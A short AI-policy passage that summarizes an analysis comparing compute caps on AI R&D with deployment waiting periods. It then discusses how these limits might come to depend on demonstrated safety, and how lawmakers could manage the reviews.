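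*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) concludes that caps are about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and that using both would be best if politics allowed. Caps slow companies immediately, while waiting periods have more lasting benefits. If both applied regardless of demonstrated safety, safety gains would translate almost entirely into lower risk, at least from capability research. But the two rules would also hold back the safest developer as much as the most reckless one, and neither would stop a company from using a dangerous model it already had.

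Any of these limits could come to depend on demonstrated safety without anyone planning it. A company whose safeguards have clearly improved will ask lawmakers why it is still under a cap written when those safeguards were worse, and its customers will ask too. If lawmakers respond by raising the cap, the company still turns its safety gain into capability, only later. Lawmakers could make this less likely by setting the date of the next review in advance and publishing the evidence they would need before raising the cap.
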